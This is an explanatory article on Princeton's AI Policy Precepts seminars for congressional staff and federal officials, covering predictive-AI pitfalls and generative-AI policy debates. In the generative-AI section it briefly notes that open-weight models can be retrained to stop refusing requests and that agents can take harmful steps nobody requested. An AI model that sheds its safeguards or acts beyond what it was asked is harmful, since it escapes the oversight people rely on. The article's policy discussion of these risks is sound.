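# Princeton's AI Policy Precepts: AI seminars for congressional staff and federal officials

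## What the program is, how a session runs and who takes part

The Princeton AI Policy Precepts are a short, free seminar program on artificial intelligence for people who work on federal policy in Washington. Princeton University announced the program in March 2024 and held the first sessions that May and June. Each round has about 18 to 25 participants. Some are congressional staff, who research issues, draft bills and prepare hearings for members and committees. The others are federal agency officials. Princeton researchers speak briefly, and then the participants discuss case studies they have read in advance.

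Princeton uses the word "precept" for a small discussion class that goes with a lecture course, where students argue over what they heard in the lecture. The program borrows the name and the format.

Two parts of Princeton run the precepts. The teachers come from the Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), a research center that the university's engineering and public affairs schools share, according to Pluribus News' *State lawmakers convene to tackle AI policy challenges*. The School of Public and International Affairs (SPIA) provides the rooms at its SPIA DC Center in Washington. According to Princeton SPIA's *NATO at 75*, the school opened the center in the Dupont Circle neighborhood in 2023 as its first dedicated space in the capital, so the center was still new when the precepts began.

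Princeton CITP describes the program as non-partisan and says it covers the concepts, opportunities and risks behind the technology that will shape federal policy over the next ten years. The program aims to give participants frameworks for problems they have not met yet and contacts in other offices who face the same problems. The first round spent one afternoon on predictive AI and one on generative AI. Predictive AI estimates what will happen to a person or case, such as whether a patient will fall ill or a borrower will default, so that someone can act on the estimate. Generative AI produces text, images, code or actions in response to instructions.

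### Why staff and agency officials

Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientist who directs CITP, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, publicized the program just before nominations closed. Their post, *Tech policy is only frustrating 90% of the time* (2024), also explains why academics should do this kind of work. They write that most of their dealings with policymakers have no discernible impact, but that when they do make a difference, it is much bigger than anything they can accomplish through academic work.

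In the post, Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason for defeatism about regulating technology, though they see some truth in the common complaints about policymakers. People who want more regulation and people who want less mostly agree that policymakers are bad at it, because they lack technical knowledge, the law cannot keep up, or they misjudge the effects of their rules.

The post argues that politicians do not have to be subject experts, since they delegate the details of legislation to staff, many of whom know their subject well. Agencies handle much of the remaining work. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, has its own technologists, though the post concedes that government has too few. If this is right, seminars should teach the people who draft bills or enforce rules, rather than senators.

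They argue that policy need not keep pace with technology because it concerns technology's effects on people. Much of the law needed already exists. The FTC has used its existing powers to act against AI companies for deceptive claims, and anti-discrimination law covers discrimination by software. Some new threats may need new statutes, but the two think such cases are relatively rare. They also don't find technology policy harder than other fields that demand deep expertise, such as health or nuclear policy. Partisan gridlock and constitutional checks slow policymaking in all of them.

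As evidence of the power of agencies, they cite President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which gave more than 50 agencies 150 tasks. The example has a weakness, because the next president can change or revoke an executive order. According to Princeton SPIA's *The Princeton AI Dialogues*, the order required agencies to appoint Chief AI Officers, and the Trump administration later adjusted that mandate to recast the officers as "Change agents and AI advocates". The officers kept a role under the new instructions, and agencies still needed people who understand AI.

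The claim that many staffers are experts is in some tension with offering them a class. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress, says in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* that neither legislators nor their staff usually work at the leading edge of science or technology. He adds that this matters more in the United States than in a parliamentary system, where civil servants develop more of the policy. Congress has to write the laws itself, with help from support bodies such as the Congressional Research Service. Both views can be true, since a staffer may know credit law thoroughly but be unable to judge a claim about a credit-scoring model. A short course can plausibly narrow that gap.

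### An afternoon in spring 2024

CITP asked for nominations on March 21, 2024, according to its news archive, and closed the form on April 5. People could nominate a colleague or themselves. CITP wanted policymakers who already faced hard questions about the development and governance of AI, or soon would, but it did not publish how it would choose among them. Participants had to commit to both afternoons, Friday, May 17 and Friday, June 21. This requirement suits a group whose members are supposed to get to know each other, but it is a lot to ask of people whose schedules depend on hearings and votes.

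Participants received case studies before each session. Princeton CITP said the cases would come from areas such as health care, employment and credit, and that it wanted to get past "familiar talking points". An agency or a congressional committee already has jurisdiction over each of these areas, so participants could arrive knowing the policy side and spend the afternoon on the AI.

The session started at 2 p.m. with forty minutes of introductions and expert presentations on the technology. After a twenty-minute break, the group held the precept proper from 3:00 to 4:20, discussing ideas, policy concerns and possible solutions. Another short break followed, then twenty minutes of "reflections", which the program page doesn't describe further. At 5:00 everyone could go up to the roof for an hour of cocktails.

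Discussion thus got at least twice as much time as lecturing. If 18 people shared eighty minutes evenly, each would speak for a little under four and a half minutes, less whatever time the instructors used. That is enough for a real conversation, whereas a group of fifty would only have time for questions.

The timetable for both afternoons totals four hours and forty minutes, excluding breaks and drinks. That is enough time for a group to analyze several cases and learn which questions to ask a vendor or a witness, but not to learn how to build or test a model, which CITP never offered to teach. Both sessions took place. Bloomberg Law's *AI Boot Camps Offer to Help Congress Navigate New Technology* mentioned them in July 2024.

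### The rounds so far

Princeton SPIA counted four rounds by May 2026. Full particulars are available for two.

| Round | Sessions | Places | Admission | Instructors named in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | May 17 and June 21, 2024 | about 18 | nomination by April 5 | Narayanan, Salganik, Kshirsagar |
| Winter 2024–25 | December 5, 2024 and January 9, 2025 | about 25 | invitation only | Narayanan, Salganik, Kshirsagar, Kapoor |
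| Fall 2025 | not found | not found | call to federal employees, closed October 3 | not found |
| One further round, by May 2026 | not found | not found | not found | not found |

Like the spring round, the winter round had two sessions five weeks apart, with cases sent ahead and a reception afterwards. According to Princeton CITP's *AI Policy Precept I*, it had about seven more places than the spring round, and admission was by invitation, whereas in spring anyone eligible could ask to come. CITP no longer assigned predictive AI to one afternoon and generative AI to the other, and announced only that the sessions would explore the future of artificial intelligence. Graduates of earlier precepts also joined the reception.

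Princeton CITP's *AI Policy Precept II* lists the same terms for the second half of the course, on January 9. The timing was awkward for congressional staff and federal officials because a new Congress had begun six days earlier and a new president would take office eleven days later. Federal offices also closed that day for Jimmy Carter's state funeral. The listing was published in advance, so it doesn't show whether the session took place at the scheduled time.

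In fall 2025 the organizers invited federal employees to apply by October 3, two days after a government shutdown began. Those sessions probably took place, since four rounds had been counted by May 2026, but Princeton's pages give no dates for them.

The date of the remaining round could not be found. The best clue is a copy of CITP's home page from March 20, 2026, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Research by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy*. The top announcement on the page was a 2026 item titled "The Princeton AI Dialogues: AI Policy Precepts". A round in spring 2026 would fit both that notice and the count of four in May, but a headline is weak evidence, and the notice may have concerned something else, such as a report on earlier sessions.

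It is also unclear whether Princeton has held any round since May 2026. Princeton SPIA's *Events* lists no precepts through October 2026, but it also omits those held in 2024, so their absence doesn't show that none took place.

### Who teaches

CITP put forward a computer scientist, a sociologist and a lawyer for the first round. Narayanan, a professor of computer science, directs CITP. He and Kapoor also contributed to an international report on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, according to Princeton SPIA. Matthew Salganik, the sociologist, has studied how well data can predict the course of people's lives. Mihir Kshirsagar, the lawyer, has a background in antitrust and consumer protection litigation, according to the biography that accompanies his *The Promise of “Public AI”*. He runs CITP's technology policy clinic, which provides research and commentary to policymakers. Princeton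 CITP's *CITP Tech Policy Clinic* lists the precepts first among the clinic's activities. Questions about the content of the first round went to Kshirsagar.

Kapoor joined the named instructors in the winter round. He works on the evaluation and transparency of AI systems and wrote the book *AI Snake Oil* with Narayanan. The two had already briefed congressional staff together in 2024.

Peter Henderson's role is less clear. His work combines law and machine learning, and CITP announced in 2023 that he would arrive from Stanford in 2024. Princeton SPIA lists him among the faculty of the wider series that includes the precepts, but CITP did not name him in its notices for the four dated sessions. He may have taught in a later round or only in the congressional briefings.

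Hilke Schellmann, a visiting researcher at CITP, attended at least one precept. The home page that Longterm Wiki copied shows her with Kapoor and Kshirsagar in a photograph whose file name identifies the event as an AI Policy Precept. CITP uploaded the photograph in October 2025, which would fit the fall round, but it could be older. Schellmann is an investigative journalist and New York University professor who studies AI in hiring and workplace surveillance, according to Tech Policy Press' *Hilke Schellmann*. Employment was one of the original case-study fields, so she may have been a guest speaker on hiring software, but the photograph alone can't confirm that.

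The program is non-partisan, but its instructors have opinions on AI policy. In the post announcing the precepts, Narayanan and Kapoor say that they have argued against specific proposals for regulating AI, and that Kapoor had testified the month before on four New Jersey bills about deepfakes, which are fabricated images or recordings of real people. He advised the legislators against relying too much on keeping powerful AI out of circulation, which he and Narayanan consider infeasible. Staffers who take the class are hearing from informed participants in the debate, and the format gives them plenty of room to respond.

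### Who takes part

What is known about the participants comes from Princeton SPIA, which reports that they have come from dozens of federal agencies and prominent House and Senate offices. It names the departments of Commerce, Defense, Justice and Homeland Security, the White House, the intelligence community and "Congressional AI leadership", which presumably means the offices of members who lead on AI. It does not name individuals or give the split between Congress and the executive branch or between the parties.

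The two rounds of known size had about 43 places between them. If the other two were no smaller than the first and no larger than the second, the program had room for some 80 to 95 people by May 2026. Spread over dozens of agencies and offices, that comes to one or two people from most of them. Princeton can fairly say that the program has reached a wide range of institutions, but it has reached none of them in depth unless participants taught their colleagues.

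Bringing congressional staff and federal officials together is the more unusual choice. A committee aide who drafts a provision on automated hiring seldom has a reason to spend an afternoon with the agency lawyer who would have to enforce it. CITP advertised relationships between the two groups as a benefit in every notice, and the required spring attendance and winter reunions both help participants build them.

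### The Princeton AI Dialogues

The precepts are the most intensive part of the Princeton AI Dialogues, a larger series that CITP and the SPIA DC Center run together. In Mercer Times' *Princeton SPIA outlines efforts to inform AI policy and educate future leaders*, Zach Vertin, the center's director, described its purpose as helping policymakers balance innovation and governance on matters from labor markets to national security.

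Briefings on Capitol Hill reach more people than the precepts and take less of their time. In spring 2024, Narayanan, Henderson and Kapoor spoke to the House and Senate AI caucuses, informal groups of members interested in the subject. Princeton SPIA counted more than 50 participants from Republican and Democratic offices at the two events. The topics included open and closed models, catastrophic risk, copyright, deepfakes and hiring. A later briefing that year covered predictive AI for Senate staff, using material from the first precept in a shorter form.

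More recent briefings have covered narrower topics. In December 2025, Narayanan, Kshirsagar and the psychology researcher Rose Guingrich briefed House and Senate staff on AI companions (chatbots that people use for company) and the dangers they pose to mental health and online safety. The offices of Representative Vince Fong, a Republican, and Senator Cory Booker and Representative Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, co-hosted the briefing. The series scheduled two briefings for April 2026 on whether AI is replacing jobs or redesigning them, with speakers including Harry Holzer, a former chief economist of the Department of Labor.

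The series also includes public events, such as a book launch for *AI Snake Oil*. Several of the Chief AI Officers also attend working dinners, where Princeton faculty look for research ideas and offer help with new federal mandates.

CITP also teaches government employees outside the Dialogues. In fall 2024 it was one of three academic institutions behind a training series from the General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that handles much of the government's purchasing and technology. More than 14,000 people from nearly 200 government organizations registered for its 21 sessions, according to GSA's *Empowering responsible AI* (2024). The precepts reach far fewer people, but a course for thousands cannot give each participant a chance to debate the lecturer.

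On September 26, 2025, CITP opened a separate, invitation-only forum for state legislators and their staff. In *The State AI Policy Forum*, Kshirsagar (2025) describes lawmakers caught between industry lobbyists who warn against regulation and advocacy groups that sound alarms. The forum's sessions follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not attribute it to anyone. CITP's notices for the federal precepts mention no such rule.

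### The teaching material

Princeton's public pages on the precepts give the subjects of the first two sessions and the three example fields, but little else about the content, and no syllabus, slides or case studies. The instructors have published a great deal on both subjects, in papers, essays and a book. That work is the best guide to what they are likely to have taught, though they may well have used different examples or arguments in an eighty-minute session for staffers.

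## Predictive AI, the subject of the first session

A bank can estimate which applicants will repay a loan by studying its past borrowers, and predictive AI automates that study. The developer collects records of each borrower's income, debts and payments, and chooses one outcome to predict, such as default within two years. A program then looks for the combination of facts that best separates the borrowers who defaulted from the rest. The result is a model, a formula that turns facts about a new applicant into a score. Finally, the bank sets a threshold and decides how to treat applicants on the wrong side of it, for example by refusing them or charging them more.

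People choose the records, the outcome, the threshold and the consequence, and the computer does only the fitting. Those four choices are policy choices, so a congressional aide who cannot write code can still ask good questions about them. Hospitals and employers use the same kind of system, and theirs are the other two fields that Princeton CITP named for its case studies.

### A worked example

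As an invented example, suppose an agency screens 10,000 people for something that will happen to 2% of them. The system flags 80% of the people it will happen to and 10% of everyone else.

| | It happens | It does not happen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The system flags 1,140 people and is right about 160 of them, or 14%. It raises so many false alarms because the outcome is rare, and 10% of the many people without it is far more than 80% of the few with it. The system still classifies 8,980 of the 10,000 people correctly, which a vendor could advertise as 90% accuracy, although a system that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate.

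Fourteen percent can be acceptable, depending on how the agency uses the flags. Flagged people have seven times the average risk, and if a flag leads to a friendly phone call, the agency can reach most of the people who need help by calling about one person in nine. But the agency will investigate 980 innocent people if each flag leads to a fraud investigation. An official who sees these numbers should ask the vendor what the tool is meant to trigger and how a wrong flag affects the person who gets it.

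The official also needs to know how common the outcome is among the people the agency will screen. If it happened to 20% of them, two-thirds of the same system's flags would be correct, so a vendor who tested the product on a high-risk group can report a much higher figure than the agency would see in the general population. Other useful questions are how many cases the system misses (40 here), who set the threshold, and how well a simple rule does on the same people.

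Vendors often quote a measure called AUC instead. It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random person who has the outcome than to a random person who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. AUC does not depend on how rare the outcome is, and a model with a good AUC can still produce many false alarms. AUC can also fall when the product is put into real use. The health records company Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) reports that a 2021 study measured 0.63 and that Epic later stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version.

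### How well models predict people's lives

More accurate models would raise fewer false alarms. Salganik, one of the instructors, had already run a large test of how accurate they can get, called the Fragile Families Challenge. For *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), he and his colleagues gave 160 teams the same data from a study of children born in large American cities around 2000. The teams had thousands of facts about each family, from the child's birth to age nine, and had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grades, eviction, layoffs and job training. Only 6% of the families in the training data had faced eviction, according to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy*, so it is a rare outcome like the one in the example above.

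The organizers scored each entry on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen. They used R², which compares a model's errors with those from predicting the average for everybody:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from predicting the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does no better than predicting the average scores 0. The best entry for grades scored 0.19, even though the teams had 12,942 variables and 2,121 training cases. The best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark regression on four variables that an expert in the field had picked. That comparison is probably the most useful part of the Challenge for an official, because any agency can demand a similar one before paying for a complicated model.

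To find out why the predictions failed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They divide the expected squared error into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

Here Y is the outcome, X is everything the data record about a person, and f(X) is the prediction. The term E[Var(Y | X)] measures how much outcomes differ among people who look identical in the data. No algorithm can reduce this "irreducible error" without different data or an easier task. The other term, "learning error", is the gap between the prediction and the true average outcome for such people. A better algorithm or more cases can shrink it.

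The interviews show that the irreducible error comes from events in the children's lives. One girl's father died after the researchers had finished collecting data, her mother became depressed, and the girl began to struggle at school. The best model predicted a grade average of 3.15 for one boy, but he reported 1.75 because he spent that term attending online school from the basement, where he played video games. His grades recovered after his mother moved him back upstairs.

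The Challenge had few families and a six-year gap between the data and the outcome. A lender with millions of recent records has an easier job, so these results don't show that every predictive system fails.

Two studies from autumn 2026, both co-authored by Salganik, test whether more data or newer methods improve these predictions. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, used data on the same families to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. The full procedure improved R² by a median of only 0.01 over a regression on a single variable. Some outcomes were much easier to predict, such as height (R² of 0.62) and household income (0.53). The study used standard machine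 learning methods and left newer ones for later work.

*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) did include newer methods. It reports a competition in which 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch adults would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some could use government records covering about six million people. The best model built on those records identified 64% of the people who had a child, and 55% of its positive predictions were right. Its F1 score, which combines the two figures on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.59. A language model and another neural network, both trained on people's life histories, scored 0.57, slightly below an older method based on decision trees.

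A model based on a survey of fewer than 1,400 people did better, with an F1 of 0.76, mostly because the survey included a question about whether they planned to have children. A model that used only those plans reached 0.64. The survey and records scores are not strictly comparable, since births were more common in the survey sample, but the survey model also scored higher when the organizers tested both on the same people. A public program may therefore gain more from adding a better question than from buying a bigger database.

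Sivak and colleagues estimate that chance in conception and pregnancy alone would cap the F1 score between 0.86 and 0.96, well above what anyone achieved. Satish, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models for Predicting Life Outcomes*, turned Dutch records into written life stories and trained a language model on them. The model predicted births better than a simple demographic benchmark, and improved further when they added a decision-tree model's predictions to the stories. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* reports stronger results from essays by people born in Britain in 1958, which suggests that free text holds information that tick-box survey answers leave out. Better models can reduce learning error, but they can't account for a death that occurs after the data end.

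### "Against Predictive Optimization"

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their main critique of these systems with Angelina Wang and Solon Barocas. They use the term "predictive optimization" for using machine learning to predict a person's future and making a decision about that person based on the prediction. A college does this if it predicts each applicant's first-year grades and admits the applicants with the highest predicted grades. It doesn't if it admits everyone above a certain test score or trains a model to imitate its admissions officers. The four reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 likely examples and examined eight important ones closely. Three of the eight come from the fields that CITP chose for the precept.

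| Tool | What the user wants to know | What the model predicts | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optum ImpactPro | medical risk | health care costs | whether a patient enters a program for high-risk patients |
| HireVue | job performance | success after joining a firm | whether to hire or interview further |
| Upstart | creditworthiness | repayment or future salary | whether to lend, and at what rate |

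The paper raises seven objections, including the problem of proxies, which the table illustrates. Optum's tool predicts costs because they are easy to measure, but people with poor access to care cost less than their health would suggest, so the model can underrate their needs. Another problem is training data. Upstart has data on defaults only for people who got a loan, and HireVue's data come from people whom employers already chose to hire, so neither company can directly observe how rejected applicants would have done. Data from elsewhere can also mislead. Some courts use a risk tool in places where violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data, and the worked example suggests how this affects false alarms.

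Even a correct prediction may not lead to a good decision. Tutoring won't help a student who is likely to drop out because the family is moving away, and setting a high bail because of predicted crime can itself make reoffending more likely. Wang and colleagues also point out that the Challenge exposed limits to prediction, and that people can game a score, for instance by stuffing a résumé with words from the job advertisement.

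Unfairness is harder to fix than vendors suggest. If an outcome is more common in one group than in another, a model whose scores mean the same thing for both groups cannot also give them equal rates of false alarms. Someone has to choose between these ideas of fairness. People also need a way to challenge mistakes, but explanations and appeals cost money, which reduces the savings that make automation attractive. In the Netherlands, a welfare fraud system led to false accusations against 30,000 parents, who had no good way to contest them, and the government eventually resigned.

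The argument about the burden of proof starts from the vendors' promises. The public has accepted these systems because their makers call them accurate, fair and efficient, so a system that fails on those terms has lost its justification. Wang and colleagues find some evidence of all seven flaws in all eight cases. They trace the flaws to steps that every such system shares, such as choosing a proxy, so they expect the next system to have them too. The paper therefore treats predictive optimization as illegitimate by default, until the developer or the agency using it answers the objections. Otherwise, critics would have to prove the same failures again for each new product. The paper offers 27 questions for this purpose, and sets a higher standard for a system that can lead to someone being jailed than for one that sends out travel advertisements.

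The evidence for the pattern is uneven. For a life insurance tool called Velogica, all seven entries in the paper's table rest on partial or circumstantial evidence. The eight cases were chosen for their importance, so they are not a representative sample. A flaw also doesn't prove that a tool is worse than whatever it replaced. It still seems right to put the burden of proof on the vendor and the agency, because they hold the data, which outsiders usually can't get.

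### Hiring tools

Outsiders can still learn a lot about hiring software. CITP helped write a fictional teaching case, "Hiring By Machine", in Princeton University's *Case Study PDFs*, though it is not known whether the precept used it. In MIT Technology Review's *We tested AI interview tools. Here's what we found*, Schellmann, the journalist who attended a precept, applied for an invented office job and answered the questions of two automated interviewers by reading a German Wikipedia article aloud. Curious Thing gave her 6 out of 9 for English, compared with 8.5 when she had spoken English. MyInterview transcribed her German as nonsense English and rated her a 73% match for the job. A psychologist working with MyInterview said the software had inferred personality traits from her voice, and Curious Thing's co-founder called the test "an extremely valuable data point".

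Schellmann also contributed to a more systematic audit, *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022), which tested two personality tools on material from 94 graduate students. A test that guides decisions about individuals should produce nearly the same ranking each time, with a correlation of at least 0.90. When one of the tools, Crystal, scored the same people from a résumé and from a LinkedIn profile, the correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.53. Crystal's scores even changed with the résumé's file format, so they can hardly be a sound measure of personality, even though the audit didn't track how anyone performed in a job.

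Researchers have since studied hiring software on a much larger scale. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) describes a study of four million real applications to 150 employers that used the same vendor. The researchers applied a federal rule of thumb that flags a job if the tool recommends one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-recommended group. By that test, 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for jobs where the tool put their group at a disadvantage. These disparities disappeared when the researchers pooled all the jobs, because good results in some jobs hid bad results in others. An agency lawyer therefore has reason to ask for figures by position.

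Employers may discover such problems and not disclose them. In *CITP's Hilke Schellmann Studies AI's Impact on Facts, Society* (Ali, 2026), Schellmann says many personnel managers have told her that their companies dropped a flawed tool without announcing it because they feared lawsuits. Other companies then keep buying the tool.

### The case for prediction

Human recruiters, judges and loan officers are also biased and inconsistent. Wang and colleagues accept this, and the fair comparison is between a model and the people or rules it would replace. The case for models looks strong for bail decisions. Lundberg and colleagues cite an estimate by Jon Kleinberg and others that replacing judges with a model could cut pretrial detention by 40% with no increase in crime and smaller racial disparities. The estimate is based on past cases, and a real court might not get the same result. Some models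 also do no better than people. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS, a commercial program.

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites a study of 15 service-sector firms, which found that hires were worse on average where managers appeared to overrule a job test more often. This is only a correlation, but it counts against the assumption that a human with the final say will correct a machine's mistakes.

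Experiments give more direct evidence. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka and Palikot, 2025) reports two experiments comparing candidates shortlisted using an AI interview with candidates shortlisted from résumés alone. The first group passed a later human interview 17.5 percentage points more often in one experiment and 20 points more often in the other. The interviewers did not know how candidates had been shortlisted. Both estimates are imprecise, and the 20-point gain is not statistically significant by the usual standard. Three-quarters of the candidates invited to the AI interview never completed it, so some of the burden fell on applicants.

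Fortune (2025) reports another favorable result. In a University of Chicago study, 78% of applicants chose an AI interviewer over a human one, and applicants the AI interviewed were more likely to start the job and still be there after 30 days. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions, so the study supports automated interviewing more than automated prediction.

CITP's later teaching gives more attention to predictive AI's successes than the 2023 paper did. In fall 2026 it worked with InnovateUS, which trains public servants, on three one-hour online sessions. InnovateUS's *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly of Predictive AI* (2026) lists them for October 20, October 27 and November 3. The series covered what prediction can and cannot do, then cases where it had helped or failed, including improved inspections and systems spoiled by bad data or feedback loops. The last session covered what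 an agency should ask before adopting a system and how to monitor it afterwards. Participants were also supposed to learn to recognize problems that prediction cannot solve.

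## Generative AI, the subject of the second session

CITP devoted the afternoon of June 21, 2024, to generative AI. A language model, the kind of generative AI behind chatbots, produces text. People use the same model to summarize a bill, write code or translate a letter, so no single outcome shows whether it works. By contrast, a bank's model for predicting loan defaults produces one number about one applicant, and the bank can later check whether the applicant repaid.

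### How a language model works

Developers start with an enormous collection of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "The capital of Australia is", it might give "Canberra" 60% and "Sydney" 25%. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows. It then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, so that the right token would get a slightly higher probability next time. Over a passage of T tokens, the program tries to make this quantity small:

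loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | the tokens before it)

The correct token adds 0.51 to the total if the model gave it a probability of 60%, and 1.39 if the model gave it 25%. The model learns grammar, facts and common patterns of reasoning during training because they help it predict the next token.

At this stage the model only continues text, and it may continue a question with more questions. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training. They train it on examples of good answers, then have it produce several answers to the same request. People or another AI system grade these answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give answers like the higher-graded ones. For mathematics and code, a computer can often do the grading. Developers also use post-training to make models refuse dangerous requests.

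The formula measures how well the model predicts what people write and has no term for truth, and a false sentence can be as fluent as a true one. A famous date appears thousands of times in the training text, but an obscure committee hearing may appear once or never. If someone asks about that hearing, the model can still produce a plausible date. Grading can make this worse. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while answering "I don't know" earns none. Developers can reduce these errors by penalizing wrong answers or connecting the model to a search engine. But fluent prose is still not evidence of accuracy, so a staffer should look up the citations.

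### Tools and agents

An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes a command, software around it runs the command and returns the result, and the model writes the next one. Engineers call that software a scaffold. In their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan describe it as the code, prompts and tooling that handle memory and access to tools.

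A chatbot's mistake is a false sentence that a reader may catch, but an agent's can be a deleted file or a payment to the wrong person. Small error rates also add up over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never recovers from an error, will finish a 100-step task 37% of the time, compared with 90% if it gets each step right 99.9% of the time. Real agents repair some of their mistakes, so this calculation is too pessimistic, but it explains why an agent can do impressive work and still be unfit to run unattended. Narayanan and Kapoor call this the capability-reliability gap. A paper they co-wrote, announced by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), proposes measuring reliability separately from accuracy.

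Agents have improved a great deal since the first round of precepts. In May 2026, Google reported that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors objected that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. They still counted the project as part of the growing evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

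### What an open model adds

The instructors have published several arguments about generative AI, though they may not have used them in the session. One concerns open models, whose published weights anyone can download, run and alter. The developer cannot recall the copies or see what people do with them, and a user with modest skill can train the model to stop refusing requests.

Kapoor argues that officials should judge such a release by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what people can already do. He assumes that would-be attackers already have search engines, textbooks and closed models, that society already has some defenses against them, and that openness has benefits a ban would destroy. An official therefore has to name a specific threat and compare the risk with and without the model. In Ali (2025), *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on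 AI Safety*, Kapoor cites a 2023 class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that showed malicious people could use a language model to create a bioweapon. He says all the information in the exercise was also on Wikipedia.

The comparison is sound, but the answer depends heavily on the baseline. If officials compare each new model with the last one, every release will seem to add little, even when ten together add a lot. Wikipedia also can't answer follow-up questions or find a beginner's mistake, so an example from 2023 is poor evidence about 2026 models.

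Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They accept that AI may lower some information barriers to a biological attack, but argue that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical know-how, and that governments can act on those, for instance by screening orders for synthetic biology products. They also estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most, so restrictions on release cannot gain much time. A few months could still matter to a hospital that has to repair its systems, and they support testing before release if it gives defenders a head start.

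### Safety in the setting of use

In March 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI safety is not a model property*. In *At a glance*, a list of their essays, they sum it up by saying that making an AI model that nobody can misuse is like making a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

Narayanan and Kapoor later illustrated the argument with phishing, in which a criminal sends a fake email to steal a password. The criminal needs a model to collect public facts about an employee and write a persuasive message, as a marketing department might. The harm comes from how the criminal combines these steps, which the model writing the email has no information about. A developer could give the model more context, such as the user's search history, but this would break a basic rule of computer security, that a system should have access only to what its task requires. They conclude that the main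 defenses belong downstream, in email filters, browsers and staff training. They accept that training models to refuse has made the models' output less harmful and slows casual attackers.

Many policymakers prefer to act on the model itself. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, supporters of this approach argue that measures at training and release can reduce the risks of later uses. The approach has a practical advantage because one safeguard at a developer covers every school and small-town utility at once, and few of those can afford a security team. Agents also weaken the argument against this approach, which assumes that a person supplies the bad intent, as in the phishing case. An agent can take a harmful step that nobody requested.

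### The caucus briefings in spring 2024

Both arguments had already been published when Narayanan, Kapoor and Henderson briefed the Senate and House AI caucuses. Princeton University lists the briefing as "AI Safety". Its topics included open models and catastrophic risk, so the staff who attended heard about the same dispute, though Princeton has not published what the speakers told them.

The speakers' views at the time are better documented. All three joined Kshirsagar and 17 others in writing a response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency that had asked for comments on models with widely available weights. *Tech policy is only frustrating 90% of the time* explains that the response built on the research on open models. The three speakers also asked the Copyright Office for a safe harbor, a legal protection for outside researchers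 who study generative AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor had published little on extinction risk by then. In July 2024, a month after the second precept, they argued that estimates of its probability were too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have neither past cases nor a precise model, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. This unreliability is a good reason not to put a single number into a cost-benefit analysis, but it doesn't mean the risk is small.

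### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor developed these ideas into a general thesis in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in control of them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

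The forecast of slow change depends on separating AI methods from their use. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people begin to use them, and organizations eventually rearrange their work. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan uses the language model as an example of an invention, an AI code editor as a product, and individuals making simple apps as early adoption. Each step takes time. Electric power did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. Where errors could cause serious harm, even building the product is slow. A program can master chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not safely let them learn by crashing over and over.

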